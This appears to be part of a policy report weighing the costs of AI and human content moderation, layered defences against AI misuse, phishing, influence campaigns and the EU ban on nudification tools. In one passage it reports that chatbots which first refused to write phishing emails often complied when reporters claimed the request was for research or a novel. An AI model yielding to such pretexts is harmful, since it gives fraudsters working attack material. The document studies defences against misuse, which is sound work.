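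By November, Meta was claiming smaller gains. The company said its AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations (quoted in Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). The March figures covered only solicitation, so they were probably among the best results rather than typical ones.

Some Meta employees doubt that the change is an improvement. They told the Guardian that the AI often misses nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and wrongly removes posts. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the Guardian article, in which one employee described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. Employees whose colleagues have just lost their jobs have reason to be critical, but they also see mistakes that outsiders don't. Meta could resolve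 much of this disagreement by publishing the error rates of human and AI moderators in each language.

The best argument for using AI may be the harm that moderation does to the people who do it. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to more than 11,000 current and former American moderators, or about $4,600 each before legal fees, after some of them sued over damage to their mental health. In December 2024, the Guardian reported on 144 former Facebook moderators in Kenya who had agreed to a psychological assessment as part of a lawsuit. All had post-traumatic stress disorder, and 81% of the cases were severe. People who sue are more likely to be ill than those who don't, so we can't use these figures to estimate how common the disorder is among moderators, but 144 cases connected with one contractor are a serious harm.

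Companies that responded to Ofcom's consultation pointed out that looking after moderators costs money too, and Ofcom acknowledged this cost but did not add it to its estimates. Software can prevent some of the harm to moderators. A hash match can block a known picture without anyone looking at it again, and Meta says AI is well suited to repetitive reviews of graphic content.

### Costs that fall on users

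When a platform closes an account by mistake, it loses the advertising revenue from one user, but that user may lose their livelihood. Suppose a small shop makes £200 a day from customers who find it on Instagram. If Instagram wrongly closes its account and takes three weeks to restore it, the shop loses £4,200. Having a moderator spend half an hour checking the decision first would cost about £10. If every closed account belonged to a shop like this, and the check caught every mistake, checking every closure would be worth the money even if only one in 400 was wrong. But the platform would pay for the checks and the shops would benefit, so the platform has little financial reason to do them.

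Automated systems can also make many mistakes at once. Meta reports that a bug more than doubled its false positives during a "very brief period" in late 2025.

In March, Meta promised that people would keep a key role in deciding appeals against account closures. In July, *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported that users whose accounts Meta's AI had deleted by mistake could often appeal only to more AI. If the AI that handles the appeal resembles the one that deleted the account, it may well repeat the mistake.

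Having a person review every appeal would be expensive but affordable. If a person had spent five minutes on each of the 165 million appeals under the Digital Services Act, the platforms together would have paid between £275 million and £536 million at Ofcom's hourly rates. Meta alone had revenue of about $160 billion in 2024.

Users also lose privacy, even when the software makes no mistakes. Under Ofcom's new guidance, an encrypted service can judge a whole group by its profile picture, its description or coded terms backed by a British police report. Martin reports that Ofcom acknowledges this kind of enforcement "may interfere significantly with users' privacy". Action against a group could affect an innocent member because of a picture someone else chose.

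*Ofcom's Proactive Technology Measures* (2025), from the lawyers' society SCL, raises the broader objection that Britain is moving towards requiring platforms to monitor everything their users post. EU law forbids governments to impose such a requirement. Checking public posts against a short list of confirmed abuse images intrudes very little. The intrusion grows when software has to interpret what people post, and strangers look at more users' pictures.

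### Work passed on to the police

Companies don't pay for what happens after they report a crime. Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent NCMEC more than 2.6 million reports in the last quarter of 2025. Reading each report for just one minute would occupy about 95 people full time, and investigating a suspect takes far longer.

Many reports give investigators too little to act on. For the high-risk service in Ofcom's model, only about a quarter contain enough information to show that a crime took place and needs police attention. A company that lowers its threshold to avoid missing anything therefore saves itself a difficult decision but gives investigators more reports to sort through. Amazon's reports from its AI training data were an extreme case because they included no files to check.

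The UK government expects the Online Safety Act to cost the justice system between £99 million and £241 million over ten years, according to DSIT's *The Online Safety Act* (2024). This estimate excludes the cost to industry and government of the requirement to report child sexual abuse, because DSIT did not quantify it.

### Why small services pay more per user

In Ofcom's estimates, the small file-sharing service pays at least three times as much per user as the largest one, and possibly more than 70 times as much. Part of the gap exists because a high-risk service has more matches to review. But building the system costs the same whether a service has 70,000 users or 7 million, which gives large companies an advantage over small ones.

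Several organisations told Ofcom that small services would struggle with set-up, human review and the legal side of reporting. One cheap option is membership of the Internet Watch Foundation, which starts at £1,000 a year and includes its hash list and matching software. Ofcom also plans to give small, high-risk services resources to help them match intimate images.

Exempting small services would save them money, but offenders could switch to them. Partly for this reason, Ofcom dropped its original proposal to exempt high-risk file-sharing services with fewer than 70,000 monthly UK users from hash matching, though it had also found that some small services host far more abuse material than the small service it had modelled. Dropping the threshold seems right for hash matching, which can cost a small service as little as £8,000 a year once it is running. Requiring the same services to run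 classifiers and employ people to check the flags would be much harder to justify.

Some services avoid the cost by withdrawing from the UK. Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* notes that several have blocked UK visitors. This keeps people in Britain from seeing the material there, unless they get around the block, but it doesn't help a British woman whose picture is still visible in other countries. If lawful services withdraw as well, their users will probably move to larger competitors. DSIT considered the effects on competition but could not estimate them in monetary terms.

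Big companies pay the regulator's costs. Only providers with qualifying worldwide revenue above £250 million have to pay its fees (Ofcom, 2025), which DSIT expects to total £539 million over ten years.

### Comparing the cost with the harm averted

Ofcom attempted this comparison for hash matching. It reasoned as follows for the high-risk service with 700,000 users:

1. Matching the content that users share publicly would produce about 32 reports a year that the police could act on.
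2. Each of these reports protects about 0.1 children from sexual abuse in person, so the system protects about three children a year.
3. The Home Office estimates the cost of such abuse to the victim and society at £107,731 per child in 2023 prices.
4. The benefit is therefore about £314,000 a year, using unrounded figures, or £2.8 million over ten years.

The ten-year cost is between £262,000 and £1.4 million, so the benefit would cover the cost even if the system protected only half as many children as Ofcom expects. For the service with 7 million users, the benefit is at least three times the cost. For the small file-sharing service, the ten-year benefit is £527,000 and the cost is between £73,000 and £997,000, so the benefit covers the cost only if the cost is in roughly the lower half of that range. Ofcom considers such a small service very unlikely to have the high-cost profile used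 for the top figure.

The second step is the weakest. Ofcom assumed that 40% of the children whom British police protect depend on reports from matching public content, based on one expert's estimate that hash matching accounts for 30–50%. Some of these children had already been abused before the police reached them, so counting the full £107,731 for each overstates the benefit. However, Ofcom put no monetary value on sparing victims the knowledge that strangers are still looking at their pictures, because it had no way to price it. For many victims, this may be the main benefit.

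DSIT expects the Online Safety Act as a whole to cost between £2.2 billion and £3.9 billion over ten years in 2019 prices, with extra content moderation making up nearly two-thirds of the total. It calculated that, to justify its total cost, the Act would have to prevent about 1.3% of a selection of online harms that includes fraud, cyberstalking and child sexual abuse. If the Act prevented 3%, every £1 spent would bring £2.30 in benefits.

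The 1.3% target is low because DSIT estimates the harms at about £26 billion a year, but DSIT's calculation can't show whether the Act reaches it. The calculation also omits the loss of privacy and lawful speech from the costs, and many harms that are hard to price from the benefits.

Neither comparison measures the effect of screening AI outputs. Ofcom's covers known abuse images, and a newly generated image wouldn't match any of them. DSIT's list of harms has no separate entry for intimate deepfakes or AI-made scams. The same calculation for AI misuse would need an estimate of how much harm screening prevents, which the cost figures don't provide.

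## How much do gatekeepers add to safeguards in the model?

Gatekeepers add only a few percentage points of protection when most offenders use a model that reliably refuses them, but they provide nearly all the protection when offenders use a model without safeguards. They add less if they miss the same cases as the model, and more if they and developers tell each other what they find.

### Adding the layers together

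Suppose misuse would cause 1,000 units of harm if nobody tried to stop it. The model blocks 80% of attempts, which leaves 200 units. If gatekeepers prevent 15% of what remains, as in the first worked example of the harm-averted formula, they prevent another 30 units. The two layers together prevent 83% of the harm, and the gatekeepers account for three percentage points of that.

If every offender instead uses an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, the gatekeepers face all 1,000 units of harm and avert 150. That 15% reduction is the only protection. The gatekeepers are no better at screening than before, but five times as much harm reaches them.

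In practice, some offenders use guarded models and others don't. The table keeps the 80% and the 15% and varies the mix.

| Share of harm from unguarded models | Averted by model safeguards alone | Averted by both layers | Added by gatekeepers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 83% | 3 points |
| 25% | 60% | 66% | 6 points |
| 50% | 40% | 49% | 9 points |
| 75% | 20% | 32% | 12 points |
| 100% | 0% | 15% | 15 points |

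Refusals can send people to other models. If half of the people whom the guarded model turns away get what they want from an open-weight model, 400 of the 800 blocked units reach the gatekeepers anyway. The gatekeepers then face 600 units and avert 90, so the two layers together avert 49%. The developer, counting only its own refusals, would still report blocking 80%.

The share of harm that comes from unguarded models also affects which layer is more worth improving. If everyone uses the guarded model, raising its block rate from 80% to 90% prevents another 85 units of harm, while raising the gatekeepers' rate from 15% to 30% prevents only 30. If half of the harm comes from unguarded models, the first change prevents about 43 units and the second prevents 90. The two are equally useful when about 27% of the harm comes from unguarded models. Nobody has measured this share for any kind of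 misuse, but it is probably well above 27% for AI-made CSAM, since the people who make it mostly avoid cloud services.

### Three views on where to intervene

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a March 2024 essay for AI as Normal Technology that defences against misuse must mostly be located outside the model. They said a model can't distinguish a phishing email from an ordinary one, and likewise can't identify most requests that would help a bioterrorist. Someone trying to make a pathogen would mostly ask ordinary questions about synthetic biology, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to be certain not to help.

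Narayanan and Kapoor see some value in model-level work. They want testers to keep attacking models, mainly to give email providers, platforms and other defenders early warning of what criminals will soon be able to do. They recommend that outsiders lead these tests, because a developer that found a misuse it couldn't prevent would have to admit it was releasing the model anyway, which gives it a reason not to look. They also want people to judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what existing tools allow. With colleagues, they found that open models added little risk in finding software vulnerabilities but substantial risk in making intimate deepfakes. The finding about vulnerabilities predates models that can carry out most of a cyberattack.

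*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply from May 2024, accepts many of these points but rejects the general rule. It argues that some measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that deciding where each belongs takes case-by-case judgement.

Save the Children argues that prevention can't rest on takedowns, because they happen after the harm has been done and has spread. Kerry Smith, who runs the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), writes that child safety "must be embedded from the outset, not treated as an afterthought". The IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* (2026) calls for a British law that would require developers to test every AI system before release, to make sure that nobody can adapt it to produce abuse images. The law would also require them to check their training data against the IWF's list of more than 3 million hashes.

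The case for acting early is strong for this material, because every copy is illegal and a platform can remove only the copies it finds. It has also become more urgent, as the Internet Watch Foundation's *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found* reports more AI-made abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. But a test before release can't affect models that people have already downloaded. A capable open-weight image model may also be unable to meet the proposed standard, since users can retrain it at home. Cleaning the training data is only a partial safeguard, because a model that has learned what children and sexual activity look like can combine the two.

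Anderljung and Hazell offer a way to choose between early and late measures. They compare the misuse that a measure prevents with the legitimate use it prevents, and call the balance the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. The formula in Anderljung and Hazell's paper multiplies four ratios:

**(number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (harm of a misuse ÷ value of a use) × (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses wrongly caught) × (effect on a caught misuse ÷ effect on a caught use)**

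A result above 1 means the harm the measure prevents outweighs the value it destroys. Later measures tend to do better on the third ratio, so *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell) advises developers and governments to prefer them where possible. It makes exceptions when the potential harm is especially large, when later measures don't work well enough, or when restricting the model would barely affect honest users.

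Narayanan and Kapoor treat AI-made CSAM as an exception to their rule, so they agree with the IWF about its main concern. The disagreement is sharper over material that is harmful only when certain people use it, such as a persuasive email or a political comment.

### Phishing emails

A phishing email tricks its reader into giving away a password or opening a malicious file. Suppose a chatbot receives one request for a phishing email for every 10,000 requests for ordinary emails, and a phishing email does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary email does good. The first two ratios multiply to 0.01. If the chatbot refuses half of the phishing requests and 10% of the ordinary ones, the third ratio is 5. If the fourth ratio is 1, the product of all four is 0.05, so the refusals prevent 20 times as much good as harm.

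If an email filter caught 95% of phishing emails and wrongly diverted 0.1% of ordinary ones, it would be 950 times as likely to divert a phishing email as an ordinary one. These figures are invented, but filters do have a real advantage over safeguards in the model, because they can check where a link leads, whether the message really came from the bank it names, and how many other people have just received the same message.

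Google says Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, or nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day. If the rate were exactly 99.9%, about 15 million a day would still get through. The percentage also combines bulk junk, which is easy to recognise, with targeted phishing, so it doesn't measure how well Gmail catches the most dangerous messages.

Criminals have adopted AI. In June 2025, the security company Barracuda and university researchers estimated that AI had written 51% of recent spam, but only 14% of the emails in which a fraudster poses as an executive or supplier to obtain a payment. Because the sample consisted of emails that Barracuda's systems had detected, it shows that filters catch a great deal of AI-written spam, but not how much they miss.

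AI matters more for phishing aimed at one person, because an attacker used to spend time researching the target and writing a message that seemed to come from someone the target trusted. In an experiment that Fred Heiding and colleagues published in late 2024, AI did all of this, and 54% of the people who received its emails clicked on the link. Emails by human experts did equally well, while generic phishing emails had a click rate of 12%. The study had only 101 participants. In a Reuters test in 2025, about 11% of 108 older volunteers clicked on phishing emails that chatbots had written, so the success rate depends on the message and the audience.

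When phishing emails are more convincing, each one that a filter misses does more harm. If a filter misses 1% of phishing emails and the click rate rises from 12% to 54%, the provider has to cut misses to about 0.2% to keep the number of clicks the same. AI can also make misses more common. A 2024 study by Khalifa Afane and colleagues found that Gmail's filter and two other widely used filters did worse when a language model had reworded the phishing emails.

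But rewording an email doesn't change where its link leads. In August 2025, Microsoft blocked an email campaign in which the attackers had probably used AI to disguise malicious code in an attachment as business language. Its systems still had other evidence, including the websites involved and the odd way the emails were addressed. This is one company's account of an attack it stopped, but it supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the best evidence appears downstream.

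A model has little evidence of a user's intent beyond what the user tells it. Reuters found that chatbots which at first refused to write phishing emails often wrote them when reporters said the emails were for research or a novel. A developer learns more by looking at the whole account. An account that requests 300 late-payment emails in the names of 40 banks is suspicious, even if each email looks ordinary on its own. AI as Normal Technology similarly argues that finding misuse afterwards is much easier than judging each request as it arrives. So even for phishing, a developer can help by monitoring accounts and closing abusive ones.

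### Covert influence campaigns

In a covert influence campaign, a government or a hired firm uses fake accounts to pose as ordinary people. A model that refused to write anything false would not prevent such a campaign, because the campaign can have the model summarise real news accurately and then add the misleading context itself. According to research cited by Narayanan and Kapoor, true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false information did.

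The campaign also needs accounts that look authentic, and only the platforms can stop it from getting them. Anderljung and Hazell suggest identity checks or a small subscription fee. A fee of $5 a month is trivial for one person but would cost an operator with 10,000 fake accounts $50,000 a month.

Developers can sometimes see a campaign more clearly than any platform can. In spring 2025, Anthropic reported on a commercial service that had used Claude to run more than 100 fake accounts on Facebook and X. Claude wrote comments and decided when each account should like, share or reply to a real person's post. Anthropic could see that the accounts were the work of one customer, while they looked to X like separate users with their own opinions.

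By October 2025, OpenAI had reported disrupting more than 40 networks that broke its rules, including networks of scammers, hackers and propagandists. The influence campaigns that developers find seem to have reached few people. In its first such report, in May 2024, OpenAI rated five campaigns on a six-point scale of impact, and none scored above 2. Anthropic said that the accounts in its 2025 case had engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, but that none of their content had gone viral.

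These findings are good evidence that using AI doesn't guarantee an audience. They are weaker evidence that the safeguards worked, since campaigns without AI often fail too. Developers also report only the campaigns they find, and careless operators are easier to find. A successful campaign whose operators ran an open-weight model on their own computers would not appear in these reports.

One campaign that did find an audience used the website DC Weekly, which researchers have linked to Russia. Its most famous story falsely claimed that Ukraine's president had bought two yachts, and members of the US Congress repeated it. In 2025, Morgan Wack and colleagues reported in *PNAS Nexus* that the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects after it began using OpenAI's models, and that readers found these articles no less persuasive than its earlier ones. AI mainly helped by producing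 enough articles to make the site look like a real newspaper. The stories spread because people shared them, and the platforms were better placed than OpenAI to limit that sharing.

OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. The model refused. The user later returned and asked it to edit a status report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead with other tools. The refusal by itself therefore probably prevented little, but the user's return gave OpenAI information that could help platforms look for the campaign's fake accounts.

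### Shared mistakes and shared information

The 83% in the first example depends on gatekeepers doing as well against the harm the model missed as they do against harm in general. They will probably do worse, because someone skilled enough to get past the model's safeguards may also be good at getting past a platform's.

Suppose careless and skilled offenders would each cause half of the 1,000 units of harm. The model blocks 98% of the careless attempts and 62% of the skilled ones, or 80% overall. Gatekeepers avert 25% of the harm that reaches them from careless offenders and 5% of the harm from skilled ones, which would be 15% of all harm if the model blocked nothing. But only 10 units of careless harm get past the model, compared with 190 units of skilled harm. Gatekeepers avert 2.5 units of the first and 9.5 of the second, or 12 in all. They therefore add about one percentage point to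 the share of harm prevented, rather than the three they would add if they averted 15% of the 200 units that get past the model.

Two layers can also fail together when they rely on the same software. If a platform checked pictures with the same classifier that the generator already used, it would learn nothing new about a picture that came straight from that generator. Different evidence, such as the age of the account or a complaint from the person pictured, would help more. A phishing filter adds so much partly because it checks links and senders that the language model never processed.

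Gatekeepers can prevent more harm when the model's developer shares information with them. Suppose the developer of the guarded model can later identify the accounts behind half of the 200 units of harm it failed to block, and tells the platforms where those accounts are active. If the platforms prevent 60% of that half and the usual 15% of the rest, they prevent 75 units instead of 30. The share of harm prevented by the developer and platforms together rises from 83% to 87.5%, even though none of them has improved its own filter.

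Companies already do some of this. In August 2025, Meta said it had worked with OpenAI to disrupt a scam centre in Cambodia. The scammers used ChatGPT to write a first text message with a link to a WhatsApp chat, then sent people on to Telegram, where they had to like TikTok videos for supposed payments. Each company could see only its own part of the scheme. Model developers can also use information from other companies. In 2024, OpenAI closed ChatGPT accounts belonging to an Iranian influence campaign after Microsoft published details about it. Nobody has published a measurement of how much harm such exchanges prevent.

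A developer can also design its system to make later screening easier. Besides adding watermarks, Anderljung and Hazell suggest, a developer could store its model's outputs so that others can check whether a suspicious text came from it. This would barely affect honest users' work, but the developer would have to keep everything they generate, and a common phrase could match by chance. Anderljung and Hazell also warn that detection often works best when its details stay private, so companies have a reason to exchange some information directly instead of publishing it.

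Sharing wrong information can do serious harm. If a developer mistakes a novelist's research for fraud and passes on the name, the novelist could lose accounts at several companies at once. A platform should therefore treat a tip as a reason to investigate, and check it against what the account has done there.

Developers of open-weight models usually have no records to share. But offenders sometimes reveal themselves by using a hosted model for another part of the work. In February 2025, OpenAI reported closing accounts that had used ChatGPT to debug a social media surveillance tool that appeared to run on one of Meta's open-weight Llama models.

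### Why the EU banned nudification tools

The Digital Services Act already required platforms to remove illegal deepfakes they knew about, and required the largest ones to reduce the risk of them spreading. But it regulates platforms, and many nudify tools aren't platforms. Seck and Maier (2026) explain in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* that the Act could apply to Grok because it was built into X, but not to a stand-alone app that gives a fake nude only to the person who asked for it. The EU's AI Act did apply to such tools, but it mainly required them to label deepfakes, and a label doesn't help the woman pictured.

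EU lawmakers closed this gap with an amendment to the AI Act. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced. It covers AI systems that make realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without explicit consent, and systems that make CSAM. The text of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) forbids a company to offer such a system in two situations:

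- The system is intended to make this material.
- The material is a foreseeable and reproducible result of how the system works, and the company hasn't taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it.

The second situation covers general image generators. Their makers can comply by cleaning training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its outputs or detecting abusive accounts, among other measures. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

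Anderljung and Hazell's formula shows why a ban makes sense here when a ban on writing emails would not. When nearly all use is misuse, a measure can be worthwhile without telling good uses from bad ones. Suppose a nudify app has nine abusive uses for every harmless one, and each abusive use does 100 times as much harm as a harmless one does good. A total ban stops every use of both kinds, so the formula's last two ratios are 1, and the ban prevents 900 times as much harm as the good it gives up.

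Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that a model can't determine whether the person in a picture consented still applies to tools with lawful uses. The regulation requires a company that offers a tool for making explicit images of real people to have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate those people's consent. Seck and Maier warn that such checks could threaten privacy, particularly for sex workers, who might have to give identity documents to a company they have little reason to trust.

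The ban excludes pictures in which the intimate parts stay covered, so it would probably have allowed many of Grok's bikini pictures. Its prohibition on using these tools applies to "deployers", which the AI Act defines to exclude people acting privately, so it probably doesn't cover a teenager who uses one at home to undress a classmate in a photo. From 2027, a separate EU directive will require every member state to make it a crime to create such a picture and then share it publicly. Lawmakers also accepted that a developer can do less about an open-weight model after release, and they made the corrective steps it must take depend on how it distributed the system.

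The Commission now enforces both laws for AI tools built into the largest platforms. Under the regulation, the first thing to examine is the platform's own risk assessment under the Digital Services Act. That could be a weak starting point, since X's published risk reports never mentioned Grok, but the Commission can also investigate the AI system directly.

The ban should also strengthen gatekeepers' older duties. The Digital Services Act's definition of illegal content includes information about illegal products and services, so if a nudify app is illegal in the EU, its adverts and app store page should count as illegal content. Once someone reports them, Meta, Apple and Google will have a legal reason to remove them, even if European regulators can't reach the company behind the app.
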